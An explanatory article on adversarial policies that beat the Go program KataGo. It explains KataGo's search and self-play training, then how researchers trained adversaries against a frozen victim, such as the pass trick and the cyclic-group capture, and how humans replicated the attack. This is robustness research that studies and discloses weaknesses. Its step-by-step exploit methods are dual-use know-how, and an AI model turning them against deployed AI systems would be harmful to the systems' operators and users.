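# Adversarial attacks on superhuman Go programs, and what they show about search

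## How does KataGo choose a move?

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays Go, an East Asian board game in which two players compete for territory by placing black and white stones on a grid. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street published it in 2019, and amateurs and professionals practise against it and use it to analyse their games. Its design follows AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, four games to one in March 2016. Experts had expected programs to need at least another ten years to reach that level, according to Plaat's textbook on game-playing programs, *Learning to Play* (2020).

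KataGo now plays far above any human by the usual measures. Yet since 2022, researchers have trained programs that beat it in most games, even though those programs lose to human amateurs. The explanation depends on how KataGo chooses a move. A neural network makes an initial assessment of each position, and a search tests that assessment by looking ahead.

### The game

*The game of Go* (Tromp, 2014) sets out all of Go in ten short rules, worded by John Tromp and Bill Taylor. Black and White take turns on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and Black goes first. On each turn, a player either passes or places one stone on an empty point. Once placed, a stone never moves to another point. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines, not diagonally, form a group, and the empty points next to its stones are the group's liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes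 off the board. If a move leaves both an enemy group and the player's own stones without liberties, the enemy group comes off first and the player's stones stay.

No move may recreate an arrangement of stones from earlier in the game. This matters most in a ko, a spot where each side could otherwise capture and recapture a single stone forever. The player who has just lost the stone must move somewhere else before recapturing. A good choice is a threat the opponent has to answer, because after the answer the board has changed and the recapture is legal. Fights over a ko can last dozens of moves.

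The game ends when both players pass in succession. Each player then scores one point for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty point that only their colour reaches. White also gets a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), which reported the first of the attacks, set the komi at 6.5 points, so ties are impossible. It used Tromp and Taylor's rules with one change. The computer removes enemy stones inside the territory of "pass-alive" groups, meaning groups that the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row. All other stones count for their owner unless they are captured, whereas human players agree at the end which stones have no hope and remove them. KataGo trained on a random mixture of rule sets, and Wang and colleagues chose this one because it was at least as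 common in the training games as any other.

A group of stones is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both, but a stone played in either eye has no liberties while the other eye is open, so the attacker would only lose that stone. The opponent can capture a group with only one eye by filling every liberty outside it and then playing in the eye. Players call a group alive if it has two eyes or can certainly make them, and dead if it cannot escape capture.

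When two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the players race to capture each other's group. In simple cases, counting liberties shows who will win. If each group has four, whoever moves first wins, but if one has four and the other has five, the group with five wins no matter who starts.

A cyclic group is a connected group that closes into a loop around other stones. Here is a very small one, with Black as X and White as O:

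```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  X  X  X  X  .
.  X  O  .  X  .
.  X  X  X  X  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
```

Black's ten stones have fourteen liberties outside the loop and one inside. Black can take the lone white stone at any time, but the space inside is too small for more than one eye. Unless Black connects the loop to living stones elsewhere or makes a second eye outside it, White can fill the fourteen outer points, play on the inner one, and take all ten stones. The attacks on KataGo capture much larger loops of the same kind.

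### The policy head and the value head

Since the 1950s most programs for such games have combined a search function, which looks ahead, with an evaluation function, which scores how good each position is. Plaat traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used it. In Go, a program can't look ahead to the end of the game, so it depends heavily on its evaluation function. The first player has 361 points to choose from, and Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo and explained it in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), puts the length of a fully played-out game at 250 to 300 moves.

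KataGo evaluates positions with a neural network. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) lists the network's inputs as the stones on the board, the last five moves, the komi, the rules in force, and a few facts the program computes beforehand, such as which stones have exactly one, two or three liberties. Most of the network's layers combine information from three-by-three neighbourhoods of points. A few layers also compute averages and maxima over the whole board and feed them back into the network, so that stones in one corner can affect how it evaluates another.

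Two outputs of KataGo's neural network matter for play. The policy head gives every legal move a probability of being worth playing, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the position. Other outputs, such as a forecast of who will own each point at the end of the game, mainly speed up training. The value head is a learned evaluator, so its estimate reflects whatever the network picked up from its training games rather than rules someone wrote about what makes a Go position good.

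### One visit of the search

Older programs looked ahead by trying every move, because a harmless-looking move can lead to an attack many moves later. They scored each line on the assumption that both sides would find their best replies. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which appeared in 2006, instead samples some lines, deliberately skips most of the others, and averages the results. It worked much better in Go. Plaat, whose generation learned the older method, describes the change as an upset to the whole field's way of thinking.

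The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. Each step, called a visit, adds one position to the tree. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, the documentation of a chess program that uses the same algorithm, divides a visit into four parts. In selection, the search starts at the root and follows one move after another, picking each by a fixed formula, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. Expansion adds that position. In evaluation, the network processes the new position once and returns a value and a set of move probabilities; if the game is already over, the true result replaces the estimated value. In backup, the search carries the value back along the path to the root, adding one to each position's visit count and including the new value in its running average.

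When the program has used all its visits, it plays the root move with the most visits. The number of visits per move is therefore the natural measure of how much a program searches. The first visit only evaluates the root, so a program limited to one visit does no search and plays directly from its policy head.

The selection formula is

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

and the search follows the move with the highest score. The symbols mean:

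- Q is the average value of all the positions examined so far beneath the move, from the point of view of the player who is choosing.
- P is the probability that the policy head gave the move.
- N is the number of visits that have gone to all the candidate moves in this position together.
- n is the number of visits that have gone to this particular move.
- c is a constant that sets how much weight curiosity gets against results. Wu uses 1.1.

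Q is higher for moves that have led to good results in the search. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high probability from the policy head but few visits, and it shrinks as n grows. An untried move has no Q yet, so KataGo gives it the average value of the parent position minus 0.2 times the square root of the total P of the moves already tried. At positions in the tree where the opponent is to move, the search applies the same formula from the opponent's side, so it looks for the replies that KataGo would favour in the opponent's place.

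Suppose a position has two candidate moves, A and B, and the policy head gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Values run from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The first visit evaluates the root at 0.30. Suppose the second visit goes to A, which has the higher probability, and also returns 0.30. The search then uses the formula to choose which move each later visit goes to.

| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed | Value returned |
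|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 + 0.39 = 0.69 | 0.13 + 0.33 = 0.46 | A | −0.70 |
| 4 | −0.20 + 0.36 = 0.16 | −0.20 + 0.47 = 0.27 | B | 0.20 |
| 5 | −0.20 + 0.44 = 0.24 | 0.20 + 0.29 = 0.49 | B | |

On the third visit, the search goes one move deeper beneath A and finds a strong reply, which the network scores at −0.70. The average for A falls to −0.20, so the next visit goes to B, even though the policy head gave it a lower probability. B returns a decent value, so the search keeps visiting it.

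This correction depended on the network, though, because the network supplied the value of −0.70. If the value head had rated the strong reply as harmless, at 0.30, A would have scored 0.66 on the fourth visit against 0.60 for B, and the search would have kept exploring the losing line.

### Learning from its own games

Wu started the network from random play and gave it no human games. It learned by self-play, that is, from games in which KataGo played both sides. For each recorded position the training data hold two things: how the search divided its visits among the moves, and who won the game in the end. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

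loss = −1.5 · log v − Σ π(m) · log P(m)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the probability that the value head gave to the result that actually occurred, π(m) is the share of visits that the search gave to move m (after some pruning), and P(m) is the policy head's probability for the same move. The first term pushes the value head towards predicting results. The second pushes the policy head towards imitating the search.

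Each round should improve play because the search examines some of the consequences of each move, so it usually chooses better than the raw policy head. Once the policy head has learned to imitate the search, the next round's search starts with better suggestions and spends the same number of visits on better lines. Better play on both sides gives the value head more accurate training data about which positions win. In Wu's first long run, a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one to replace it. That run lasted 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games.

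Each game gives the value head only one result to learn from, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy head benefits from long searches, because a short search seldom strays far from what the policy head proposed. As a compromise, Wu used long searches on a quarter of the turns (600 visits at first, later 1,000) and short searches of 100 or 200 visits on the rest, and recorded only the turns with a long search. The forecast of who owns each point also helps the value head, because after a loss it shows which part of the board the network had misread, which the result alone does not show.

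### How strong it is, and how anyone knows

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest network with a reliable rating in 2022, which was trained in a much longer run on volunteers' computers. They estimate that this training used about 57 million games and would have taken a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor, at least 15,881 days.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" gives two estimates of how strong a 2022 KataGo network is without search. One comes from the Go server KGS, where bots running a very slightly weaker network without search ranked among people whom the European federation lists in or near its top 100. The paper notes that KGS is a rough guide, because people play casually there, some may cheat by consulting a program, and a human can play the same bot repeatedly and adjust to it while the bot does not change.

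The second estimate uses Elo ratings, which turn match results into a single number, with a lead of 400 points standing for odds of about ten to one. Human professionals have such ratings, but the 2022 network had not played them, so Wang and colleagues compared it with them indirectly, through other programs. ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook, had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals while searching 80,000 visits per move. They assumed that it would beat the best living player, rated 3845, at least nine times in ten, and so rated it 4245. A later version of ELF was 150 points stronger, and the best network from Wu's paper was slightly stronger still, which puts that network at about 4395 with 80,000 visits. Cutting its search to 1,600 visits lowers its rating by about 834 points. The 2022 network, with no search, won 27 of 3,200 games against that reduced opponent,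 which puts it another 823 points lower, at about 2738, the level of a weak professional.

Playing the 2022 network against itself with different amounts of search then gives an estimate of how much search adds to its strength. Searching with eight visits per move adds about 325 rating points, which would place the network among the world's top 500 players. Its estimated rating is superhuman above 128 visits and reaches 4500 at 512, more than 600 points above the best human's. Across the range Wang and colleagues tested, each doubling of visits raises the rating by roughly the same amount.

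Several steps in this estimate are uncertain. Twenty wins out of twenty are compatible with a true win rate of 83%, and the step from 1,600 to 80,000 visits is an extrapolation. But even with an error of 500 points, the program would still rank above every human at 512 visits, and the attacks succeeded against it at thousands of visits or more. More fundamentally, the estimate assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if one player beats a second and the second beats a third, the first will beat the third by a predictable margin. Without that assumption, no chain of matches could place KataGo on a human scale.

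### Average-case and worst-case strength

A rating measures a player's average-case strength, based on results against the opponents it happened to meet. Worst-case strength is how the player does against the opponent that suits it least, and it can be much lower. For example, someone who always plays rock does very well against people who favour scissors but loses every round to someone who always plays paper.

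Game theory has a measure for the worst case. The exploitability of a player is the result that the best possible opponent would get against it, minus the result that perfect play on both sides would give:

exploitability(player) = max over opponents of result(opponent, player) − value of the game

A perfect player has an exploitability of zero. If colours are assigned at random, perfect play in Go gives each side half the points on average, so a program that loses 90 games in 100 to some opponent has an exploitability of at least 0.4. Researchers can only establish a lower bound, because Go has about 10^172 possible positions and nobody can compute the best possible opponent. They have to train an opponent to beat the program as often as possible.

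As expected, KataGo does not play perfectly. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) tested it on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can settle, to measure how far it falls short. It was less clear whether any opponent could find large weaknesses and steer a whole game into them, and there were good reasons to doubt it. Self-play seems to give a program an equally strong opponent that is rewarded for exploiting its mistakes, so easy exploits should turn up in training and disappear. Wang and colleagues point to a similar method in image recognition, where training on deliberately misleading pictures makes classifiers somewhat harder to fool. Idealised forms of self-play also provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Self-play can go round in circles in games like rock-paper-scissors, but Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that real games such as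 Go become more transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A tends to beat C) as the players get better.

KataGo's training differs from the classic version of the theorem, in which each player finds a true best response to the whole history of the other's play. KataGo learns from a moving window of recent games against a copy of itself, with the same policy and value heads. If both copies misjudge the same kind of position, neither will tend to play toward it, and the training games will seldom show how to exploit the mistake. Wu had already met a small form of this problem. During training, the program adds random noise to the policy head's probabilities at the root so that unexpected moves get a chance. But even when such a move was good, the network's first evaluation of it could be poor, and the search then dropped it. Wu therefore forced some extra visits to every move that had received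 at least one. These visits become a vanishing share of a long search, and after them the search again relies on the network's own values.

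## How were the programs that beat KataGo found?

Researchers had already exposed weaknesses in much simpler programs trained by self-play by freezing a program and training a new opponent solely to beat it. Wang and colleagues applied this method to Go and added a tree search that predicts KataGo's replies.

### Attacks on simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked neural networks that control humanoid figures in a physics simulator. Another group had trained these networks in pairs, each against older versions of its opponent, for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.

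Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker from scratch for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. The new blocker got a reward only at the end of a game, for winning. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never learned to stand up, yet the runner fell over without the two touching. The new blocker won 86% of games, while the ordinary blocker won 47%.

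To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues blinded it by replacing its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the contorted blocker in 99% of games, although it did worse than before against the ordinary one. So seeing the blocker's posture was making the runner fall. Opponents that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the falls. Further training against the contorted blocker protected the runner from it, but when the researchers repeated the attack, they got another blocker that won at least as often, this time by tripping the runner.

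These simulated robots moved less well than people do. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up to the Go attacks, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note that this left open whether the robots were vulnerable only because they were not very capable. There was also reason to doubt that the method would work in Go, because a slight change in how a joint moves can topple a simulated robot, whereas a Go program chooses among separate moves and the attacker has to bring about real blunders. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so success would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too.

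### What the attacker may do

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do and know. Here the attacker plays ordinary Go, so it can only place stones or pass. The victim's network is frozen, so it doesn't change however many games it loses. The attacker can run that network on any position and read the outputs, but it can't see the weights, so it can't directly calculate which change to a position would mislead the network most. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has it, even if the program's maker keeps the weights secret. KataGo's weights are public, so the researchers chose this restriction themselves.

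The requirement to win by legal play rules out some easier attacks. At about the same time, Lan and colleagues showed that adding two carefully chosen moves to a position could make KataGo play badly when it searched with fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can choose the opponent's moves has simpler ways to win, such as making the opponent resign.

Freezing the victim also makes the attacker's problem simpler. In an ordinary two-player game, the best move depends on an opponent who may adapt. A frozen victim responds to each position with fixed probabilities, so its replies become part of the environment, like the bounce of a ball. The attacker then has a one-player problem:

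find the adversary that maximises P(adversary wins), where each of the victim's replies b in a position s has the fixed probability π(b | s)

The attacker does not start with KataGo's policy, π, for every position that may arise, so it has to learn from games. If it learned perfectly, it would be the best possible opponent against π, the one used to measure π's exploitability.

Wang and colleagues judged an attack by how much computation it used as well as by its win rate. As Tseng and colleagues point out, a program can always win half its games against a copy of itself, so anyone who repeated KataGo's entire training could reach a 50% win rate without finding any weakness. Training for longer, or searching more deeply than KataGo, could raise the win rate further.

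### Victim-play

The adversary was trained with a modified version of KataGo's own training program that replaced self-play with victim-play. In victim-play, the adversary plays against the frozen victim and learns only from its own turns, because the aim is to exploit the victim rather than imitate it. The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and each evaluation took about 2% as much computation.

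The adversary started with random weights, because it could not copy the victim's weights under the threat model and because Wang and colleagues wanted it to explore odd ways of playing instead of turning into another strong Go program. But a random network loses almost every game to a strong opponent, so it learns little from the results about which moves were better than others. KataGo's additional outputs helped, because a prediction such as who will own each point can improve even when the adversary loses every game.

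The other remedy was a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish the networks from every stage of its training, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. In the second attack, the curriculum continued after the adversary reached the 2022 network. The victim then began to search, with two visits per move, then four, then eight, and the adversary had to win three-quarters of its games before each further increase.

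### A search that predicts the victim

An adversary using KataGo's ordinary search would choose moves as if its opponent played the same way it does. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search and called the new version adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS).

At positions in the tree where the adversary is to move, the search applies the usual selection formula with the adversary's own policy and value heads. Where the victim is to move, the basic version runs the victim's network and samples a move from its policy head. Unfinished positions where the victim is to move do not count towards visits or average values, so the search uses its budget on the adversary's own decisions.

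Suppose the adversary is considering a trap. One reply refutes it and leaves the adversary with a value of −0.9, while every other reply leaves it with +0.8. An ordinary search that discovers the refutation sends more and more visits to it, and the trap's average sinks towards −0.9. Now suppose the victim's policy head gives the refutation a probability of 5%. Adversarial MCTS values the trap at

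0.95 · 0.8 + 0.05 · (−0.9) ≈ 0.72

and is likely to play it. The move may be terrible against a good player, but the search is looking for moves that work against this victim.

The prediction is accurate only for a victim that plays straight from its policy head. A victim that searches may find the refutation after all. Wang and colleagues built more accurate versions, at a higher price:

| Version | How it predicts the victim's move | Cost |
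|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Samples from the victim's policy head | One evaluation of the victim's network for each new position where the victim is to move |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Does the same, but averages the policy head over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does | Up to eight times as much for predicting the victim |
| A-MCTS-R | Runs a new search on the victim's behalf at each of its turns in the tree | Multiplies the cost of the adversary's search by the victim's visits |

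To run the last version in full against a victim with a million visits, an adversary with 600 visits would need about 600 million simulated visits per move. The group therefore trained both of its adversaries with the version that needed the least computation.

The adversary lost some games because it didn't simulate the victim's search. In 50 games against a victim with a million visits, the second adversary lost nine, and in five of those it had reached a winning position and then let the victim escape. When Wang and colleagues went back to these five positions and simulated the victim's search, the adversary found the right move in all of them. This took only 10 simulated visits for each of the victim's turns in two positions, 100 in another, and 10,000 and 100,000 in the other two. So even a rough simulation of the victim's search can help, with a small fraction of the computation a full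 simulation would take.

Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar method and used it on a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo.

### The pass-adversary

The first attack took 20.4 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day's work by a V100 processor. That is 0.13% of Wang and colleagues' minimum estimate for training KataGo. After about 92,000 training games, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network, which played without search.

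The adversary takes a small territory in one corner and scatters a few weak stones across the rest of the board, which it leaves to KataGo. KataGo then passes, although it could easily capture most of these stones and win by a wide margin. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. When the computer counts the points, the adversary scores for its corner, but KataGo gets nothing for the empty points around the scattered stones, because both colours reach them and the groups around them are not pass-alive.

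In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move on the board, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and its network predicted a lead of 134.5 points on average, but it was one pass away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted these results almost perfectly, so neural networks can judge such positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo was trained on too few such games in self-play.

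Scattering stones is not enough on its own. The group tested this by writing simple programs. The best of them, which plays random moves as close to the edge as it can, won 45% of its games when KataGo played Black without search, usually because of the komi. None of the simple programs worked well against KataGo with four visits or more.

In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, several commenters argued that KataGo had lost on a technicality, since human players would have removed the scattered stones as dead and KataGo would have won. One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under the scoring rules used in these games. KataGo also has an option to pass early as a courtesy to human opponents, but the researchers had switched it off, so KataGo did blunder under the rules it was playing by.

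Another commenter made a stronger criticism, arguing that search is supposed to correct the network's mistakes. As soon as the search tries a pass and the opponent's pass in reply, it finds that the game is lost. Hardly anyone uses KataGo with too little search to find this, so the commenter saw no real fault in how its developers had trained it.

The measurements largely support this second objection. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a 2022 workshop paper, reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be nearly superhuman. For a later version, Wang and colleagues retested the pass-adversary with settings closer to those of real matches. It won only 15% of games against KataGo with eight visits. When the adversary simulated the victim's search, it won 88% at eight visits but only 8% at 16, and the attack failed from 32 visits on. On this evidence,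 the pass-adversary exploited an error in KataGo's network that a very small search corrects.

### Blocking the trick and attacking again

The group then changed KataGo's code to block this trick. According to *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, they did this to keep new adversaries from getting stuck on it. The modified KataGo could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside its own pass-alive territory, at which point passing could no longer lose it the game. The change also stopped it from playing inside that territory, since it might otherwise fill in its own liberties and lose the stones.

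The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly in normal play. Without search, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original. But the patch made KataGo newly vulnerable in standoffs called seki, where whichever side plays first loses its stones. The right decision there is to pass, which the patch forbids. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they started training one adversary from an early KataGo network instead of from random weights. That adversary learned to set up these standoffs, and it consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original.

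The main run, which also began from random weights, produced the cyclic adversary, a program that lures KataGo into building a loop of stones and then captures the whole loop. It won all 1,048 games against the patched 2022 network playing without search, and all 1,000 against the unpatched one, so it did not rely on a side effect of the patch. Unlike the pass-adversary, it still won most games when KataGo searched deeply. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before, although KataGo had been in public use for years.

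The adversary came to target loops in stages. Kellin Pelrine, the group's Go expert, studied games from successive points in its training. Early on, it won mainly against the weakest networks in the curriculum, through captures in which he could see no plan. After about 220 million training steps, it was regularly beating the 2022 network playing without search. It surrounded a large group that was short of liberties, sometimes a loop but more often not, with kos and with single stones that KataGo could have captured at once. KataGo would often fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, and lose the whole group.

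From about 270 million training steps, nearly all the adversary's wins came from capturing groups that formed loops. It still struggled against KataGo with search until almost 500 million steps, when it began to set traps that made the capture unavoidable several moves in advance. Training ended at 545 million steps, against a victim that used 131,072 visits per move.

The whole run took 2,223 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the first version able to beat the 2022 network playing without search took only 164, so more than nine-tenths of the computing came later. Most of the computing went to the victim's search, because the work needed for each training game rises in proportion to the victim's visits. This is also why the adversary needed less than 2% as many training games as KataGo but much more than 2% as much computing.

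Wang and colleagues put that share at 14%. They knew how much compute an earlier stage of KataGo's training had used and assumed that each later piece of training data took at least as much to produce, which gave their minimum of 15,881 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues accounted for the later stage's larger networks and longer searches and estimated 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the adversary's share to 10%. By either estimate, the attack took much less compute than training a rival to KataGo, but it would still have taken a single V100 about six years.

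### An exploit or better play?

Wang and colleagues looked for a failure of transitivity, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats some other player, and that player beats the adversary. General skill at Go can't produce this loop, because an adversary that beat KataGo by playing better should also beat the weaker players KataGo beats. They would not have counted it as an attack if a program had beaten KataGo with a tenth of the training compute, since it might simply have found a more efficient way to learn Go.

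KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, but the adversaries that beat KataGo lost to Tony Wang, a novice at Go who co-wrote the paper. He played two games against each, beating the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass-adversary by 253.5 and 314.5, on a board with 361 points. The scores appear in *Human games*, another page on the project's website.

Four games against a member of the team are weak evidence, so the group also put the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month, where anyone could play it. It played more than 2,300 games and ranked at around 17 kyu, which is novice level. Kyu ranks count down from about 30 for a beginner to 1, and the dan ranks of strong amateurs come after that. A 17 kyu player should almost never beat even a weak professional, yet the adversary won every game against the 2022 network, which without search is about as strong as a weak professional.

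The adversary was at some disadvantage in this comparison. Its search has to predict the opponent's replies, and against people it did so using the 2022 network without search, which plays differently from a person. Wang and colleagues conjecture that an accurate model of its human opponents would not have raised its win rate much, but they did not test this.

Their main reason is that the adversaries do poorly even against other versions of KataGo. By the end of its training, the pass-adversary won nearly every game against the 2022 network but only about 22% against an older, weaker one. The cyclic adversary began its training curriculum against a very early network, and its win rate against that network fell as it learned to beat the strongest one. Pelrine did not think the early network was any better at recognizing the danger. When far ahead, it tended to play defensive moves even when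 they were unnecessary, as human beginners do, and some of those moves happened to save the group.

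## How does the cyclic attack win a game, and who can use it?

The cyclic adversary plays Go about as well as a novice, so it is badly behind for most of a game. It wins by capturing one very large group that KataGo could have saved. Every point the group occupied goes from KataGo to the adversary, so losing 50 stones shifts the score by at least 100 points, enough to erase almost any lead.

### One game, move by move

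Kellin Pelrine, a 6 dan amateur, annotated a typical win by the adversary for the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, about twelve times what it needs for a superhuman rating, and had the patch against early passing. The adversary, a version from shortly before the end of training, played White with 600 visits.

White's opening was poor. By move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human playing Black would have had a large advantage. At move 20 White started a small group in one quarter of the board that any good player would call dead. White played most of its other stones low, on the second and third lines from the edge, and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helped White later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it could safely ignore several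 white moves there.

At move 74 White began to use its dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded Black's stones in the top left, which had meanwhile joined into a loop unconnected to the rest of Black's position. The black loop now had white stones inside it and a ring of white stones around it.

Black's last chance to save the loop came at move 189. Pelrine marks a point where one black stone would have saved it and kept a huge lead, and he thinks even someone who had played for a few months might have found such a move. A beginner who saw the ring closing would try to connect the loop to a safe group or capture some of the stones around it. KataGo, as Black, played elsewhere and lost by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

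The adversary gives up so much of the board that it loses by a wide margin when the attack fails. In ten sample games from *Adversarial policies in Go*, played against KataGo with 4,096 visits, it won eight by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. Wang and colleagues found that it built loops and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

Pelrine also studied ten games that the adversary lost. In each, KataGo had built a loop that was complete or missing one stone. In four, the adversary could have captured the loop at once or on its next turn, but it let KataGo rescue the stones. In the other six, KataGo broke through the adversary's surrounding stones by capturing some of them or by connecting to another group. Those moves might mean that KataGo had detected the threat, but Pelrine notes that most of them would also be normal ways to finish a game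 when far ahead.

### KataGo's estimates during the game

In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured the error on the same logarithmic scale that KataGo's training uses for the value head. A 50% estimate scores 0.69, and 99% confidence in the wrong result scores 4.6. In the games KataGo lost, its average error stayed well above that of ordinary self-play until about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

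Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth first. In one game against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary captured the loop at move 273. Before that, KataGo's estimates of its own chances ran as follows:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

These swings happened during a ko fight, when the true chances of winning can also change from one move to the next. But the adversary's estimates for the same game changed much more slowly and were less confident. The two value heads had learned from different games, KataGo's from self-play and the adversary's from games against KataGo. The adversary could therefore estimate that it had a fair chance of winning from a position it would lose against any competent opponent.

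### The same weakness in other programs

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it occasionally beat other programs too. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, an open-source program that follows DeepMind's published methods, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF 80,000. At these settings, both programs beat the 2022 network with 128 visits in most games, so Wang and colleagues expect both were superhuman.

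Tests on individual positions suggest that these programs judge loops no better than KataGo does, despite the adversary's low win rates against them. In a comment on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), David Wu reported running Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero, on positions with cyclic groups. All three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. Wu thinks the win rates differ mainly because the adversary had trained to beat KataGo and not the others. Its search also still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often expected the wrong move.

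An experienced Go player gave a fuller explanation in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the research team's summary of its work. While the adversary is setting its trap, its opponent has many moves that preserve its winning position. Two programs with the same blind spot may choose different ones, and one may wreck the trap without detecting it. The adversary has learned how KataGo tends to play, so it leaves open escapes that KataGo tends not to take. Even after reaching a winning position, the adversary often makes several blunders that KataGo doesn't exploit but another program might.

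### Playing the attack by hand

Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then played it without a computer's help. He placed a small group where the program would surround it, surrounded the resulting loop of the program's stones, and made the capture certain before the program defended. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

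In Pelrine's game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had the inner group ready by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to close its own loop. KataGo's mistake came later, when it left the loop undefended. Pelrine had surrounded the loop by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when none of the loop's stones could escape. According to *Human games*, this KataGo network was newer than the one the adversary had trained against, and probably at least as strong.

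He also beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games when it used 4,096. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program available there. He captured the loop in the remaining game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and finally nine handicap stones, which are extra stones that the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins, and won each time. A professional with nine handicap stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or computer. The extra stones also made the attack harder to set up, because the program's stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start. By move 141 he had closed a ring with many gaps in it. The program could easily have made its group safe or captured important stones,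 but it did neither and resigned after losing the group.

Other players have repeated the attack by hand against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF, the Chinese program FineArt and the open-source program Sai. A user of the Chinese video site Bilibili also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving it a nine-stone handicap. These wins show that the attack works on programs from several developers, but its success rate is hard to estimate without counts of the failed attempts. The early evidence was weaker for Golaxy, another Chinese program. A video showed it misjudging prepared positions, but Tony Wang, the novice who had beaten the adversary, cautioned that this did not prove anyone could reach such a position in a real game.

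The attack still takes skill. "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs" compares Pelrine's level to that of an international master in chess and warns most readers that they probably couldn't do it, although the recipe seems reliable for someone with sound basic skills. The experienced player quoted above has found that most people are much less reliable than the adversary at setting the trap, because they have not practised against one program's habits. But once they are winning, they usually close every escape, so their version of the attack should work better against unfamiliar programs. A further page of *Adversarial policies in Go* records that Pelrine later used a different trick, found by another adversary, to beat a KataGo network that had been retrained against the cyclic attack.

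### Are these programs still superhuman?

"There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs" argued in February 2023 that a program that loses repeatedly to a human amateur should not be called superhuman. Some readers objected that a computer had found the winning method, using a sizeable fraction of KataGo's training compute, and that people were only carrying it out. The writer answered that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer with their wins. Pelrine had learned an idea rather than a list of moves, and he had to apply it in new positions, as he would after lessons from a human coach.

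One objector used Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, as an example. If someone trained a program to find Carlsen's weaknesses by querying a perfect simulation of him millions of times, it would be doubtful who had really beaten him. The objector expected such a program to find flaws, but thought only another top grandmaster could exploit them. The flaw in KataGo was different because a much weaker player could exploit it.

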